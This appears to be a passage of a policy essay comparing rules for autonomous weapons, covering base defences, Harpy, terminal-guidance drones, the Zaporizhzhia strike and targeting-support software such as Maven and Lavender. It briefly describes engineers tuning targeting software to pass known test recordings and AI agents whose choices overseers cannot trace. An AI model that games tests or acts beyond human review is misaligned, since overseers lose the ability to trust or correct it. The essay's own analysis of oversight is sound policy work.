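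American policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, requires tests to show that weapons work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" (Deveraux, 2026, *A Human-Centric Framework*). The requirement is sensible, but the adversaries in a peacetime test are colleagues playing a part. Even clever colleagues have only weeks to find a weakness, while a real enemy has years and much stronger reasons to keep looking.

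A weapon with new software is in effect a new weapon, so earlier test results may not apply to it. If the manufacturer updates the software every month and each version needs 3,000 new trials, the army must run 36,000 trials a year. Testing each version on old recordings would take far less work and would catch many accidental changes. But engineers who know which recordings the software must pass can improve its score on them without improving it anywhere else. If the army skips updates to keep its test results valid, it will be using software that the enemy has had time to learn to defeat.

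Finally, someone has to know the right answer in each trial. On a test range this is easy, because the director told one actor to surrender and another to fake it. With footage from a real war, reviewers must often guess whether a man beside a mortar was firing it or walking past, and he may no longer be alive to ask. Even a celebrated event can remain uncertain, as the two stories about the robot in Kharkiv show. If reviewers mislabel even 2 per cent of cases, their labels can't verify an error rate of 0.1 per cent.

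### Simulation, slow release and the human record

Supporters of a performance standard point out that simulation can supply millions of trials, including ones too dangerous to stage with actors. Simulation is very good at finding failures, since engineers can check whether a mistake in the simulator also happens in the field. It is much weaker as proof of safety. Three million trials without an error would bound the error rate in the simulator at one in a million, but the error rate in the field depends on how closely the simulated smoke, mud and frightened people resemble real ones.

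A staged release would start with uses in which mistakes harm few people and extend to harder ones only as results come in. The most useful version would at first give the software no power to fire. It would run on piloted drones and record whom it would have attacked, while the pilots made the real choices. This would produce thousands of cases involving a real enemy without adding any deaths. The cases would still be incomplete, because pilots go where they expect to find the enemy, and some of the pilots' choices would be wrong. But reviewers could focus on cases where the pilot and the software disagreed, especially when the pilot saw someone surrendering and the software marked a target.

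Logging attacks would continue the test after deployment. Deveraux, writing for the US Army War College, proposes set procedures for investigating unintended attacks and a database of mishaps like the military's database for aviation safety. These would help engineers and commanders learn from mistakes that somebody notices, but a mistaken attack can be harder to notice than an aircraft crash. If a drone kills a wounded man in a field between two armies, the side that launched it may never learn that he was wounded. The log would record the attack as a success unless reviewers examined apparent successes as well as complaints.

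Nobody has properly measured soldiers' error rates either. Trabucco and Heller cite a finding that human misidentification caused nearly half of civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan, but like their friendly-fire figure, this is a share and doesn't show how often soldiers misidentify people. It would be unreasonable to demand 30,000 perfect trials of a machine simply because soldiers' error rate is unknown. Sparrow describes several standards a machine might have to meet, from soldiers' actual record to near-perfection, and anyone who chooses the strictest needs to explain why soldiers may fall short of it.

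Anyone who claims that a weapon would do better than soldiers needs error rates for both, and at present has neither for recognizing people who are surrendering or wounded. The lack of data on soldiers is not evidence that a machine is good enough. Staged tests could provide a partial comparison. An army could put its soldiers, drone pilots and software through the same mock surrenders, with the same actors and smoke, and publish how many people each would have shot.

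## What each rule requires of a system that defends a base

A weapon that shoots only at drones doesn't have to recognise a surrendering soldier. Emil Michael, the US defence under secretary responsible for research and AI, described such a weapon in March 2026 while explaining the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. He told Pirate Wires (2026) to imagine hundreds of drones arriving at a military base at night, when everyone is asleep. There would be too many for people to fight off, but a defence system using AI could shoot them down with a laser. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that Michael used the same example on a podcast, asking "who could oppose" a laser that did this autonomously.

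Few people in this debate object to the laser. The ban on targeting people allows it, and so does the ICRC, within limits. The example shows that it can be impossible for a person to approve each shot, which is a serious objection to requiring human approval without exception. But it isn't evidence about weapons that attack people, because none of the targets is a person. Michael told the podcast that the military is developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk. He called automatic defence against a hypersonic missile low risk because it would happen in space, against "something that's trying to get you". Neither reason applies to someone walking towards a fence at night, who may be an attacker, a shepherd or a soldier coming back from patrol.

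The base in the example would also normally have someone on watch, who could switch the laser to automatic even if they couldn't approve hundreds of shots.

### How automatic defences work

Existing defences mostly work this way. Horowitz wrote in *War on the Rocks* in May 2025 that a person normally controls the Phalanx gun directly and switches it to automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can track. The US Navy has used the gun since 1980, including against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) says that the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems have automatic modes for raids that would overwhelm the crew, and that the crew can quickly take back control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

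The US Army put a version of Phalanx on land in 2005 to protect bases in Iraq from rockets and mortar shells. Its target profile is a small object on a ballistic path towards the base. Shells that miss could fall on a town instead of in the sea, so the land version fires shells that destroy themselves in the air. The crew's main job is to make sure no friendly aircraft is in the line of fire.

Israel's Iron Dome also calculates where each rocket will land and does not fire at those heading for open ground. This check saves expensive interceptors, and it makes the decision to fire depend on what would happen if the system did not.

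Vehicle crews have the least time to react. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away at 250 metres a second arrives in 0.4 seconds. Active protection systems, such as the Israeli Trophy, detect the grenade by radar and fire a burst of metal pellets at it. No crew could approve even one such shot in that time. The crew can only switch the system on or off, for example turning it off when their own infantry are close to the vehicle.

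Counter-drone guns and lasers have a harder recognition task, because a small drone can look like a bird on radar, but it flies slowly enough for a person to help. Many of these systems add a camera so that software or an operator can check what the radar has found. A laser must also hold its beam on one spot for some seconds to burn through, so it can attack only one drone at a time.

### Guns that can detect people

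Some guns that guard borders can detect people. Samsung developed the SGR-A1 for the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea, where the army tested it around 2010. It has cameras, heat sensors, a machine gun, and a loudspeaker and microphone for challenging anyone who approaches. Published accounts disagree about whether it can fire by itself. Some describe an automatic mode, while the company said in 2010 that an operator had to give the order to fire.

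Another South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II, has a clearer history. Its manufacturer, DoDAAM, said in 2015 that the original version could fire automatically, but that all its customers had asked for safeguards. The company then required an operator to enter a password before the gun could shoot. A manufacturer's account of its own sales is weak evidence, but it suggests that armies buying such guns didn't greatly value the ability to fire without an operator.

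Israel has had remotely operated machine guns along the Gaza border since about 2008. Cameras and other sensors detect people near the fence, and soldiers in a control room decide whether to fire. Israeli officers said at the time that they would keep a person in the loop, at least at first. There is no confirmed case of these guns selecting a human target automatically.

All three guns have most of the hardware for an autonomous weapon that targets people. An outsider can't tell from the turret whether a person must approve the shot, which is the verification problem that Scharre and Lamberth described.

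### The local-defence exemption

American policy has treated defences against objects separately since 2012. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. It exempts certain weapons for "local defense". The table compares the exemption in the directive's 2012 and 2023 versions.

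| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | "Human-supervised" | "Operator-supervised" |
| What the weapon may select | Targets, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets" | "Materiel targets" |
| What it may respond to | "Attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" | The same |
| What it may defend | Manned installations, and manned platforms such as ships from on board | The same, including with networked weapons located elsewhere |
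| Unmanned vehicles and vessels | Not included | Included once deployed, with no requirement that the attack be time-critical or a saturation attack |

In both versions of the directive, the exemption excludes weapons that select people as targets, but neither version bans them. Such a weapon needs approval from three senior officials at each stage, and Horowitz stresses that the directive doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. The directive doesn't apply to mines, although they have long been used to kill people who approach a base.

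The change of wording matters in borderline cases. An army rifle is materiel, so a gun that targeted rifles in people's hands would fit the 2023 phrase more easily than the 2012 one. A truck with a driver seems to fit both. Breaking Defense quoted the analyst Zachary Kallenborn, who thought the new exemption for unmanned vehicles made it easier to develop an armed robot dog, as long as it defended itself only against equipment. But Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the revision did not radically change the 2012 policy.

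The exemption also addresses one of Michael's complaints. SecurityWeek reports that, by Michael's account, which Anthropic partly disputes, the company offered exceptions for the drone swarm and the hypersonic missile. Michael replied that nobody could predict every exception the military would need over 20 years. The directive exempts a category, defined by the kind of target and the weapon's purpose, rather than a list of cases, so it covers the drone swarm without anyone having to foresee that particular attack. The wording may soon change, because President Trump ordered a rewrite on 5 June 2026, to be finished within 90 days, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

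### Getting counter-drone weapons onto bases

The Pentagon has since focused on how long it takes to approve the weapons themselves. In a memo dated 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, describes measures to speed up safety reviews and radio-frequency approvals, and to authorise tested systems in days or weeks instead of months.

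Hegseth issued a corrected version on 5 November, mostly to change which lawyers handle the reviews. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force in charge of counter-drone work. None of the measures Vincent describes concerns whether a person approves each shot, but they could affect how cautious officials are. An official who holds back a weapon because it might hit a medical helicopter must now record the danger from drones, so the Pentagon needs to record the danger to the helicopter just as carefully.

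Congress has been more explicit about automation. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in its May 2026 text, would require the Army to set standards for networked, autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones with "minimal operator intervention". One vehicle's sensors could direct another's gun. The standards would cover weapons that protect ground vehicles and similar platforms rather than bases, though the same gun could probably protect both. They remain as section 113 in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December.

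"Minimal" human input could mean that an operator presses a button once for each drone or once a night. The ban on targeting people permits both, since the weapons are for use against drones, but the human approval rule requires a press for each drone.

### One night under three rules

Suppose a base faces three threats in one night. A rocket appears 3 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second. Later, 100 drones appear 2 kilometres away, flying at 50 metres a second. Finally, the sensors pick up several people 300 metres from the fence, walking towards it at 1.5 metres a second.

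| Threat | Time until it arrives | Ban on targeting people | Human approval rule | Performance standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 10 seconds | The machine may fire | A person must approve the shot | The machine may fire if it has passed tests against rockets |
| 100 drones | 40 seconds, or 0.4 seconds per drone for one approver | The machine may fire | A person must approve all 100 targets | The machine may fire if it has passed tests against drones |
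| People on foot | 200 seconds | A person must choose any target | A person must approve any target | The machine may fire only if it has passed tests on people |

If the radar needs two of the ten seconds to work out the rocket's path, and the gun must fire at least three seconds before impact, a person has at most five seconds to approve the shot. Someone already at the console could press a button in that time, but could hardly check anything. There is also little to check, because almost nothing else that small and fast follows a ballistic path towards a base. Approval here would usually satisfy only the weak form of the rule and would prevent few mistakes.

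The rule is harder to meet against the drones, because one approver would have only 0.4 seconds for each. Cummings says an attentive person needs half a second just to notice a problem and react. If each decision took five seconds, the base would need 13 approvers on duty at once, and on most nights they would have nothing to do.

More approvers might not be enough, because the weapon also takes time to destroy each drone. A laser that needed three seconds per drone would destroy 13 of the 100 in 40 seconds, so the base would need eight lasers even if no one had to approve the shots. Michael's example depends on having enough firepower as well as on removing the human approver.

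An officer could also approve the swarm as a group. Forty seconds is enough to see that 100 small objects are approaching in formation, that none is sending a civilian signal, and that no friendly aircraft is expected. The officer could then order the system to destroy every drone-sized object in that part of the sky for the next minute. According to CNAS, the Defense Department calls a weapon semi-autonomous if a person has selected a specific group of targets, even when the weapon then picks among them. The human approval rule, read strictly, requires approval for each target, so its supporters would have to relax it. They would lose little, since a drone can't surrender or become a civilian on the way.

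The people on foot leave the approver the most time, 200 seconds, which is 500 times as long as for each drone. Even with twelve people, that is nearly 17 seconds each. This allows the checks that best distinguish attackers from shepherds. The operator can zoom in, check whether a patrol is due back, switch on a light and call out a warning, and then watch how the people react.

A performance standard would allow all of this, but it could also let the gun fire without it if tests first showed that the gun could tell attackers from everyone else. Because so few of the people near most fences are attackers, even software with 99 per cent accuracy could flag as many harmless people as attackers, as in the town of 10,000. An army with 200 seconds to spare has little reason to accept that many false alarms.

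Arrival time understates the danger from people with rifles or rocket launchers, who can attack from 300 metres without coming any closer. But the ban allows an automatic defence to intercept their rockets, because rockets are objects. Once the attackers open fire, guards can also tell who is attacking and shoot back.

### Harder nights

Speed and numbers can make individual approval impossible against people too. If 200 armed people run at the fence at 4 metres a second, they cover 300 metres in 75 seconds. One approver then has 0.375 seconds per person, slightly less than for the drones.

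An officer could approve the attackers as a group, but this works less well than it does for a swarm. Within a minute some attackers will be wounded and others may have their hands up, and a gun that picked its own targets within the group would have to recognise them. No published test shows that any gun can. Ten operators with remote guns would each have 75 seconds to deal with 20 attackers, or 3.75 seconds per attacker, and they need not be at the base. Defenders also have older weapons. A machine gunner can fire at a crowd and stop when it surrenders, and the 1997 mine treaty allows mines that a soldier sets off by hand.

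These alternatives won't always be enough. A post with three defenders and no link to anyone else might survive with autonomous guns and fall without them. Supporters of a ban on targeting people have to accept that risk. This is the best military argument against the ban in base defence, though it applies far more to a small post under mass attack than to the large base in Michael's example.

A truck bomb is a hard case because it has a driver. At 20 metres a second, it covers 300 metres in 15 seconds. The ban would let a machine fire because the target profile describes a truck, even though the driver would probably die. The ICRC's additional limits would forbid this because an ordinary truck is not a military objective by nature. The human approval rule would leave the decision to a guard, but guards also make terrible mistakes. American soldiers at checkpoints in Iraq repeatedly shot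 at families who had not understood a signal to stop.

Concrete blocks can help more than any of the rules. If they force the driver to zigzag at 5 metres a second, the same 300 metres takes a minute, which is long enough for one guard to judge one truck. A driver who rams the blocks also reveals a good deal about his intentions. Besides automating its defences, a base can gain time by altering the ground around it, which a drone over enemy territory cannot do.

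A light aircraft could be a lost civilian, a suicide pilot or a drone with nobody aboard. Ukraine has converted light aircraft into long-range attack drones, so size and speed no longer show whether anyone is aboard. At 60 metres a second, an aircraft 5 kilometres away arrives in 83 seconds, which is enough time to try the radio, fire a flare and ask air traffic control. The ban would let a machine shoot the aircraft down without any of these steps, because its target profile describes an aircraft, not a person. The ban protects civilians least in this case and the approval rule could help most, although the crew of the Vincennes had longer and still shot down an airliner by mistake.

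An enemy might want an American base's defenses to kill civilians or allied troops, because the host country might then restrict American access to the base. Senator Ruben Gallego warned in June 2026, in a letter that DefenseScoop obtained, that adversaries could trigger accidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems.

Jamming is less of a problem for a base than for a drone far from its pilot. The guns don't move, so the army can connect them to the control room with buried cables that radio jammers can't affect. But an enemy can still cut cables and destroy equipment. At the start of its attack on 7 October 2023, Hamas used drones to knock out communications towers and remotely operated guns on the Gaza border.

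Guns that could choose people themselves might have kept firing where they still worked but had lost the link to their operators. But Hamas took about 250 hostages back into Gaza that day, and a gun set to shoot anyone near the fence could have killed them. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 contained a sensible rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. If communications failed, the weapon must not select targets that an operator had not already chosen. A base could apply this rule to guns aimed at people and still let its rocket defences keep operating.

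### What the base should build

A gun that may fire by itself at rockets but not at people needs separate modes, and software alone does not separate them reliably. A metal stop on the mount can keep the barrel from pointing low enough to hit anyone on foot. If the lowest angle is 10 degrees, the line of fire passes about 53 metres above a person 300 metres away on flat ground. An inspector can see the stop but cannot check software by looking at the gun. But a drone flying 20 metres above the ground stays below the line of fire until it is 113 metres away, about two seconds before it arrives. The stop therefore suits guns that defend against falling rockets and mortar shells, while guns for low-flying drones must rely more on software and a locked switch.

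Sensor checks should stop the gun when the evidence conflicts. The system should refer the decision to a person if it detects a civilian transponder signal, a heat signature too large for a small drone, or a friendly aircraft near the line of fire. The check needs a sensor that can fail independently of the first, for the same reason that a human approver needs one. When a rocket is seconds from impact, nobody will have time to consult a person, so the designers must decide beforehand which of these signs still justify holding fire.

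Limits on area and time keep an approval from remaining in force after the facts it was based on have changed. The 2023 directive requires weapons to complete attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, and otherwise to stop or request an operator's input. For a base, automatic mode might cover only the airspace above and around it, and switch off after five minutes unless the officer on watch renewed it. Five minutes is more than seven times as long as the swarm needs to arrive. If rockets fall every night without warning, the time limit would have to be longer, or the rocket defence would be off when it was needed.

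The abort control has to stop the weapon before it fires again. It will rarely save the first object fired on by mistake, since a missile may reach its target within seconds, but it can save the second if the operator sees what the weapon has just hit. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, a crew would have good reason to want both the control and a display showing why the system had classified an aircraft as a missile.

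Logs should record the sensor data, the mode, who set it, and why the gun fired or did not fire. A Senate committee's June 2026 draft of the defence bill includes several of these features. It would require supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could supply the record of wrongful shots needed to weigh against the "risk of inaction" in Hegseth's memo.

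A base is an unusually good place to collect such evidence. Its guns are still there to examine after they fire, and wreckage often falls where investigators can reach it. Testers could also run person-recognition software on the fence cameras without giving it control of a gun. After enough harmless approaches of different kinds, they would know how often the software raised false alarms at that base. They would still know almost nothing about how it responds to someone surrendering, because hardly anyone surrenders at the fence of a quiet base.

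## What each rule requires of systems that find or strike targets

People who send a weapon out to search have few of the advantages they would have at a base. They don't control the ground, they may lose the radio link, and the weapon often destroys itself along with the evidence. They also have to make their main choices before they know exactly what it will find. Whether such a weapon complies with the human approval rule therefore depends on whether choosing the search area and the type of target counts as approving the target.

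### Harpy and its library of radars

The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition that dives on radars whose signals match its stored library. Its operators define the search area before launch, and it can search for two and a half hours, according to one account cited by Sari. According to this and other accounts Sari cites, Harpy breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact. An enemy can therefore save a radar by switching it off, but then can't use it against aircraft, which is much of what the attacker wants.

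The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), says operators can launch Harpy "without prior intelligence on the target's location". With an ordinary anti-radar missile, a pilot fires at a radar that someone has already found. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, concludes that the last human decision with Harpy is the decision to launch. IAI told Saxon in 2015 that there was "always a man-in-the-loop in all target acquisition processes", although its own publicity described Harpy loitering for hours and attacking radars autonomously. A newer brochure, IAI's *HARPY* (2025), calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". If the decision to launch were enough to put a person in the loop, every weapon would comply with the human approval rule.

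A better test is whether the operators would call it a mistake if the weapon hit a different object that fitted the profile. Suppose scouts have found one missile battery with two radars. If Harpy searches within 2 kilometres of the battery, with only those two radars' signals in its library, the operators have in effect chosen the targets. If it searches within 50 kilometres, an area 625 times as large, with every known hostile radar in its library, they would accept a hit on any of them and have approved only a category of target.

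The CCW exception for targets that users have identified themselves makes a similar distinction. But the June 2026 draft extends the exception to a "group of targets", and an army could call all the radars on a front a group.

The ban on targeting people allows both uses of Harpy because its target profile describes a radar. The human approval rule forbids the wide search unless Harpy reports each radar it finds and waits for an answer. Saxon argues that designers should slow autonomous weapons down enough for people to apply reasoning and law while the weapons operate. A gun that has to stop a rocket has no time for this, but a weapon that can circle for two and a half hours can usually spare 30 seconds. The main obstacles are that the enemy may jam the link or switch off the radar while the operator is looking.

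Harpy is also one of the easier autonomous weapons to test against a performance standard, because engineers can play it thousands of recorded signals. But Russia and Ukraine both operate S-300 air defence missiles, so a weapon that passed the tests could still attack its own side's radars if it identified them only by type. A sensor that only listens also can't detect whether a radar is on an empty hill or beside a block of flats. A licence would have to confine the weapon to places without civilians or require a second sensor.

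### When the pilot loses the link

A drone with terminal guidance can finish an attack after losing its radio link, because its software follows the vehicle that the pilot marked on the screen. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes how one pilot's signal dropped several times before the screen showed that the drone was waiting for confirmation of a target. Within about six seconds, the message changed from "Aim" to "Attacking", and the drone flew on without further input.

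*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) quotes a Ukrainian pilot, call sign Mex, who attacked what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away and said he could not have hit it without such software. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reported that Russian developers had begun mass-producing a similar weapon, the Tyuvik drone, which they say strikes autonomously after an operator determines the target.

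All three rules allow these attacks because a person picks the vehicle, but only as long as the drone follows that same vehicle. Mex said that the software had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, and that if he marked a point during the approach, two or three kilometres out, it would adjust to the car. That corrects his aim when there is one car on the road, but if an army truck and an ambulance were parked side by side, the same adjustment could amount to choosing between them.

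The facts can also change during the approach. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 72 seconds to cover 2 kilometres, which is long enough for a truck to stop outside a shop. If the link has gone, nobody can cancel the attack. To keep the pilot's approval meaningful, designers could limit how long a drone may fly after losing contact. A 20-second limit would let it cover about 550 metres. They could also make the drone abandon the attack if smoke or trees hide the target, instead of looking for something similar.

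Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reports that, according to the Ukrainian defence ministry, some long-range drones navigate by comparing roads and rivers with satellite images, then analyse live video to identify military equipment in the final phase. A planner who sends such a drone to hit any bomber parked at an airfield has approved a group of targets but not a particular aircraft. A strict approval rule would forbid this, though the planner probably knows more about the airfield than most drone pilots know about a truck they target.

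### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, one of them a 19-year-old student. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian experts think an operator programmed a drone to fly to a particular site, such as the petrol station. They think that as the drone approached, its computer searched for an object it had been trained to recognise, such as a propane tank, and steered the drone into it.

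The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the roughly six in the group was transmitting. This is fairly strong evidence that no one was steering them by radio. However, the evidence comes from one side in the war, and the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

None of the three rules handles this case well. The ban on targeting people would allow the attack, because a propane tank is an object. Supporters of the approval rule would say nobody approved the tank, but the Russian army could answer that an officer chose the petrol station and the software only chose where to hit it. A performance standard might not help either, since a drone that recognises propane tanks perfectly could still kill the customers.

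The ICRC's additional limits would forbid the strike, because a petrol station is not military by nature and civilians were present. The strong form of the approval rule would also forbid it if it required someone to see the site shortly before impact, since a person who approves a target hours earlier can't know who will be there when the weapon hits.

### Drones that search for people

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, said that autonomous drones had already hunted soldiers in a test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. Ten quadcopters reportedly cut their radio links, searched for targets and attacked. The Ukrainian news site dev.ua adds that operators had programmed them to fly 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes, then switch to "Terminator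 mode" and start searching. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and a manufacturer has an obvious interest in advertising its drones.

If the account is true, the operators chose a place where they expected to find the enemy and left everything else to the software, so they approved no individual target. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", Kokhanovskyy said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. The operators' knowledge of the area would also have been ten minutes old when the search began, long enough for someone walking at 1.5 metres a second to cover 900 metres.

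Both the ban and the approval rule forbid this use. A performance standard would also forbid it unless the drones had first passed tests on people, including people who were surrendering or wounded. The reported result can't replace those tests. Piloted drones later found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", which shows what the earlier drones hit, but not whether the soldiers had their hands up or whom those drones passed over. Small Wars Journal points out that weapons operating without a data link may leave no video or operator's log.

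The truck shows how little might separate a legal drone from an illegal one under the ban. If the manufacturer removed people from the software's target list but left vehicles on it, the same ten drones could still search the same area.

### From a video feed to a strike order

Targeting support software does much of the searching without carrying a warhead. The US military's Project Maven is the best-known example. It applies image recognition to drone video, satellite pictures and other intelligence, and marks what it finds for human analysts. Sari describes the formal process that NATO armies follow between such a mark and a planned attack. For a suspected rocket launcher under some trees, it would go roughly like this:

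1. **Discovery.** Software or an analyst notices the vehicle and records where it is.
2. **Development.** Analysts collect what else they know about it in a target folder, including what it does and why it matters to the enemy.
3. **Quality control.** Other staff check whether the intelligence is accurate and recent.
4. **Validation.** Officers and legal advisers decide whether the vehicle is a lawful target. They put it on a list of targets, a list of restricted targets or a list of things that nobody may strike.
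5. **Ranking and approval.** Staff rank the targets by how much each attack would help the commander's plan. The commander approves the ranked list, which then serves as an order to attack.
6. **Positive identification.** Just before firing, the crew confirms that the vehicle in front of them is the one in the folder.

If the launcher is about to drive away, a single team may do all of this in minutes. Sari finds that armies now use software at every stage, though no existing system automates the whole process. Maven's best-documented use is in discovery. Quality control is harder to automate, because someone has to judge whether a source is credible. Israel's Gospel system reportedly checks whether a suspect's phone is at a particular address before it alerts an analyst, but a match can't confirm that the suspect is holding the phone.

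An officer at the end of this process can reject what is on the list but can't easily see what earlier stages left out. Suppose an informant reports that a clinic has moved into a building, and the software discards the report because the informant has been wrong before. The officer may spend ten minutes carefully reviewing the file and never learn about the clinic. If the list puts the targets that are easiest to recognise at the top, the officer may also mistake them for the most important.

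AI agents built on language models would make these omissions harder to trace. Davidovic explains that such an agent can decide when to consult a person. Its memory might include a case where tree shade changed the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle, leading it to accept a weaker match the next time. The agent could then give different answers in two situations that look identical to the officer. Davidovic argues that neither the developer's intentions nor the commander's would explain why it picked one truck over another, even if people exercised judgement when they built and tested it. Watching the agent work wouldn't reveal the reason, because it processes too much for anyone to follow without another AI.

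### The gap between nominating and attacking

The ban forbids a drone that finds men with rifles and attacks them. Suppose an army splits this system in two. Software on a server finds the men and sends their pictures to an officer, who presses a button for each man, and a drone then locks on and attacks. The same software has picked the same men, but the ban no longer applies, because the software is not a weapon and a person orders each attack. The split system also satisfies the weak form of the approval rule, and a performance standard for autonomous weapons would not require anyone to test the software.

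Armies already work in roughly this way, as the dispute over Israel's use of Lavender showed. Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* argues that rules on autonomous weapons are not enough for this reason. It calls on states to stop using AI to recommend targets until they have agreed on new rules. Those rules should:

- prevent AI from being the primary basis for decisions about life and death
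- let people refuse to have their personal data used in these systems
- require states to keep traceable records, and to disclose which targeting functions they use and what harm results.

Article 36 fears that the software will reproduce biases in its data, encourage mass surveillance and sort whole populations into people to attack and people to leave alone. Some governments say that these tools could protect civilians. Article 36 replies that attacks have so far increased, with little human checking, and that imagined benefits should not outweigh harm that has already happened.

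The opposing view is that existing law and better staff work would be enough. Whoever approves a strike must already do everything feasible to verify the target, whatever software proposed it. Sari notes that under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, checking that a target is on an approved list does not fulfill this duty, and that Denmark requires several types of information, preferably independent of one another. On this view, an officer who approves a man as a target because the software listed him is already doing the job badly, and armies should enforce the steps they have. A complete halt would also remove software that detects when a rocket launcher is parked next to a school, if the same program recommends targets.

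The law seems adequate for judging a single careless approval, but it is weaker against a commander who makes careful checking impossible. Whether a check is "feasible" depends partly on how many analysts are free and what else they have to do, so a headquarters that demands 1,000 targets a day can leave its officers little time to verify any of them. Outsiders also can't tell whether an army followed its own procedures. Article 36's demands for traceability and disclosure would help with both problems, and an army could meet them while still using the software.

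Its other demands would be harder to apply. If people could refuse the use of their data, enemy soldiers would be the first to do so, though a narrower rule could stop companies from handing over their customers' records. The term "primary basis" is also vague. If software picks out a man, and an officer then studies his file for an hour, either the software's output or the officer's review could be the primary basis for the strike. A clearer rule would require a written reason, and evidence from a source the software did not use, before anyone may attack a person it has nominated.

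### What the rules demand of designers and commanders

None of the three proposals lists all its practical requirements, but each implies a fairly definite set. The table covers weapons that search for and strike targets. The approval column uses the strong form of the rule. Armies could apply the same requirements to officers who approve targets that software has nominated.

| | Ban on targeting people | Human approval rule | Performance standard |
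|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted target profiles | Objects only; things people wear or carry count as people | Any lawful target, because the profile only proposes | Only profiles on which the weapon has passed tests |
| Area and duration | No limit from the ban itself; the ICRC would add limits | Approval ends after a set time, or when the weapon loses track of the target | Only the surroundings, seasons and numbers of civilians that the tests covered |
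| Information for the approver | For attacks on people, enough to choose the person | A recent view of the target and its surroundings, the sources, and any evidence against attacking | For whoever launches the weapon, its error rates and a warning if conditions differ from the tests |
| Time per decision | No minimum | A minimum for each kind of target, and a limit on targets per shift | No minimum if the weapon passed without an approver |
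| Test evidence before release | The weapon ignores people, including crews who leave their vehicles | The weapon can't attack without approval, and approvers catch planted false targets | Separate rates for wrongful attacks, bystander deaths and missed threats, repeated after updates |
| Logs | The profile loaded and the object it matched | What the approver saw, for how long, and what they decided | Every possible target detected, including those the weapon spared |
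| Who can suspend use | A weapons inspector who finds that a profile matches people | The approver for one attack; a legal adviser or commander for the whole system if checks become careless | A testing body outside the chain of command |

The minimum time should depend on what the approver has to check. Half a minute might be enough for a radar on an empty hill, if the approver has a map and a live picture. Checking a person whom software has linked to an armed group through phone records needs far longer, because a live picture can't confirm the link. An army that doesn't have time for such checks should nominate fewer people as targets.

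A testing body's power to suspend a weapon does little good if the body learns about problems too late, and a drone unit may launch hundreds of weapons before the body reads the first log. The unit's own commander therefore needs the same power, along with a rule that stops launches automatically after, say, two unexplained attacks.

### How armies could cheat, and what an inspector could find

An army could evade the ban by finding people with a profile that describes an object, such as a motorcycle or a burning campfire. It could also keep a separate file that adds people to the target list, and load it after the inspectors leave.

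Inspectors could remove the warheads from a sample of drones, put the drones in front of mannequins and actors, and see whether any drone locked on. They could also read the target list. Ukrainian investigators were able to do this with the Zaporizhzhia wreckage because the Russians had not encrypted the computer. The next model may well be encrypted, so a treaty would need to require states to open their software to inspectors.

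The easiest way to evade the approval rule is to redefine approval. An army could count the launch as approval, as IAI appeared to do, or let an officer approve a "group" that covers half a province. It could also add a button that approves everything on the screen. If a drone has no antenna and doesn't trail a fibre-optic cable, nobody could have approved a target after launch. But this doesn't prove that the drone chose its target, since a missile flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. An inspector would need the logs to find out whether approvers were really checking targets, and could compare the time spent on each decision with the number of planted false targets the approvers caught.

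A performance standard gives manufacturers a reason to favor easy tests and to describe updates as too minor to need new ones. An inspector could compute a digital fingerprint of the tested software, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single line, and compare it with the fingerprints of the software in weapons chosen at random from army stores. This would reveal untested versions without revealing how the software works. The inspector would also need records of where each weapon went, because a fingerprint would not show that a unit had flown a drone licensed for open desert over a town.

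Targeting support software is the hardest to inspect, because it runs on servers in a headquarters and leaves no wreckage. An inspector would depend almost entirely on records of which program nominated each target, what data it used, and what the officer added. Few armies would show such records to a rival during a war. They could still publish how many nominations their officers rejected each month, which would reveal very little about individual targets.

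## Which rules governments and companies have adopted

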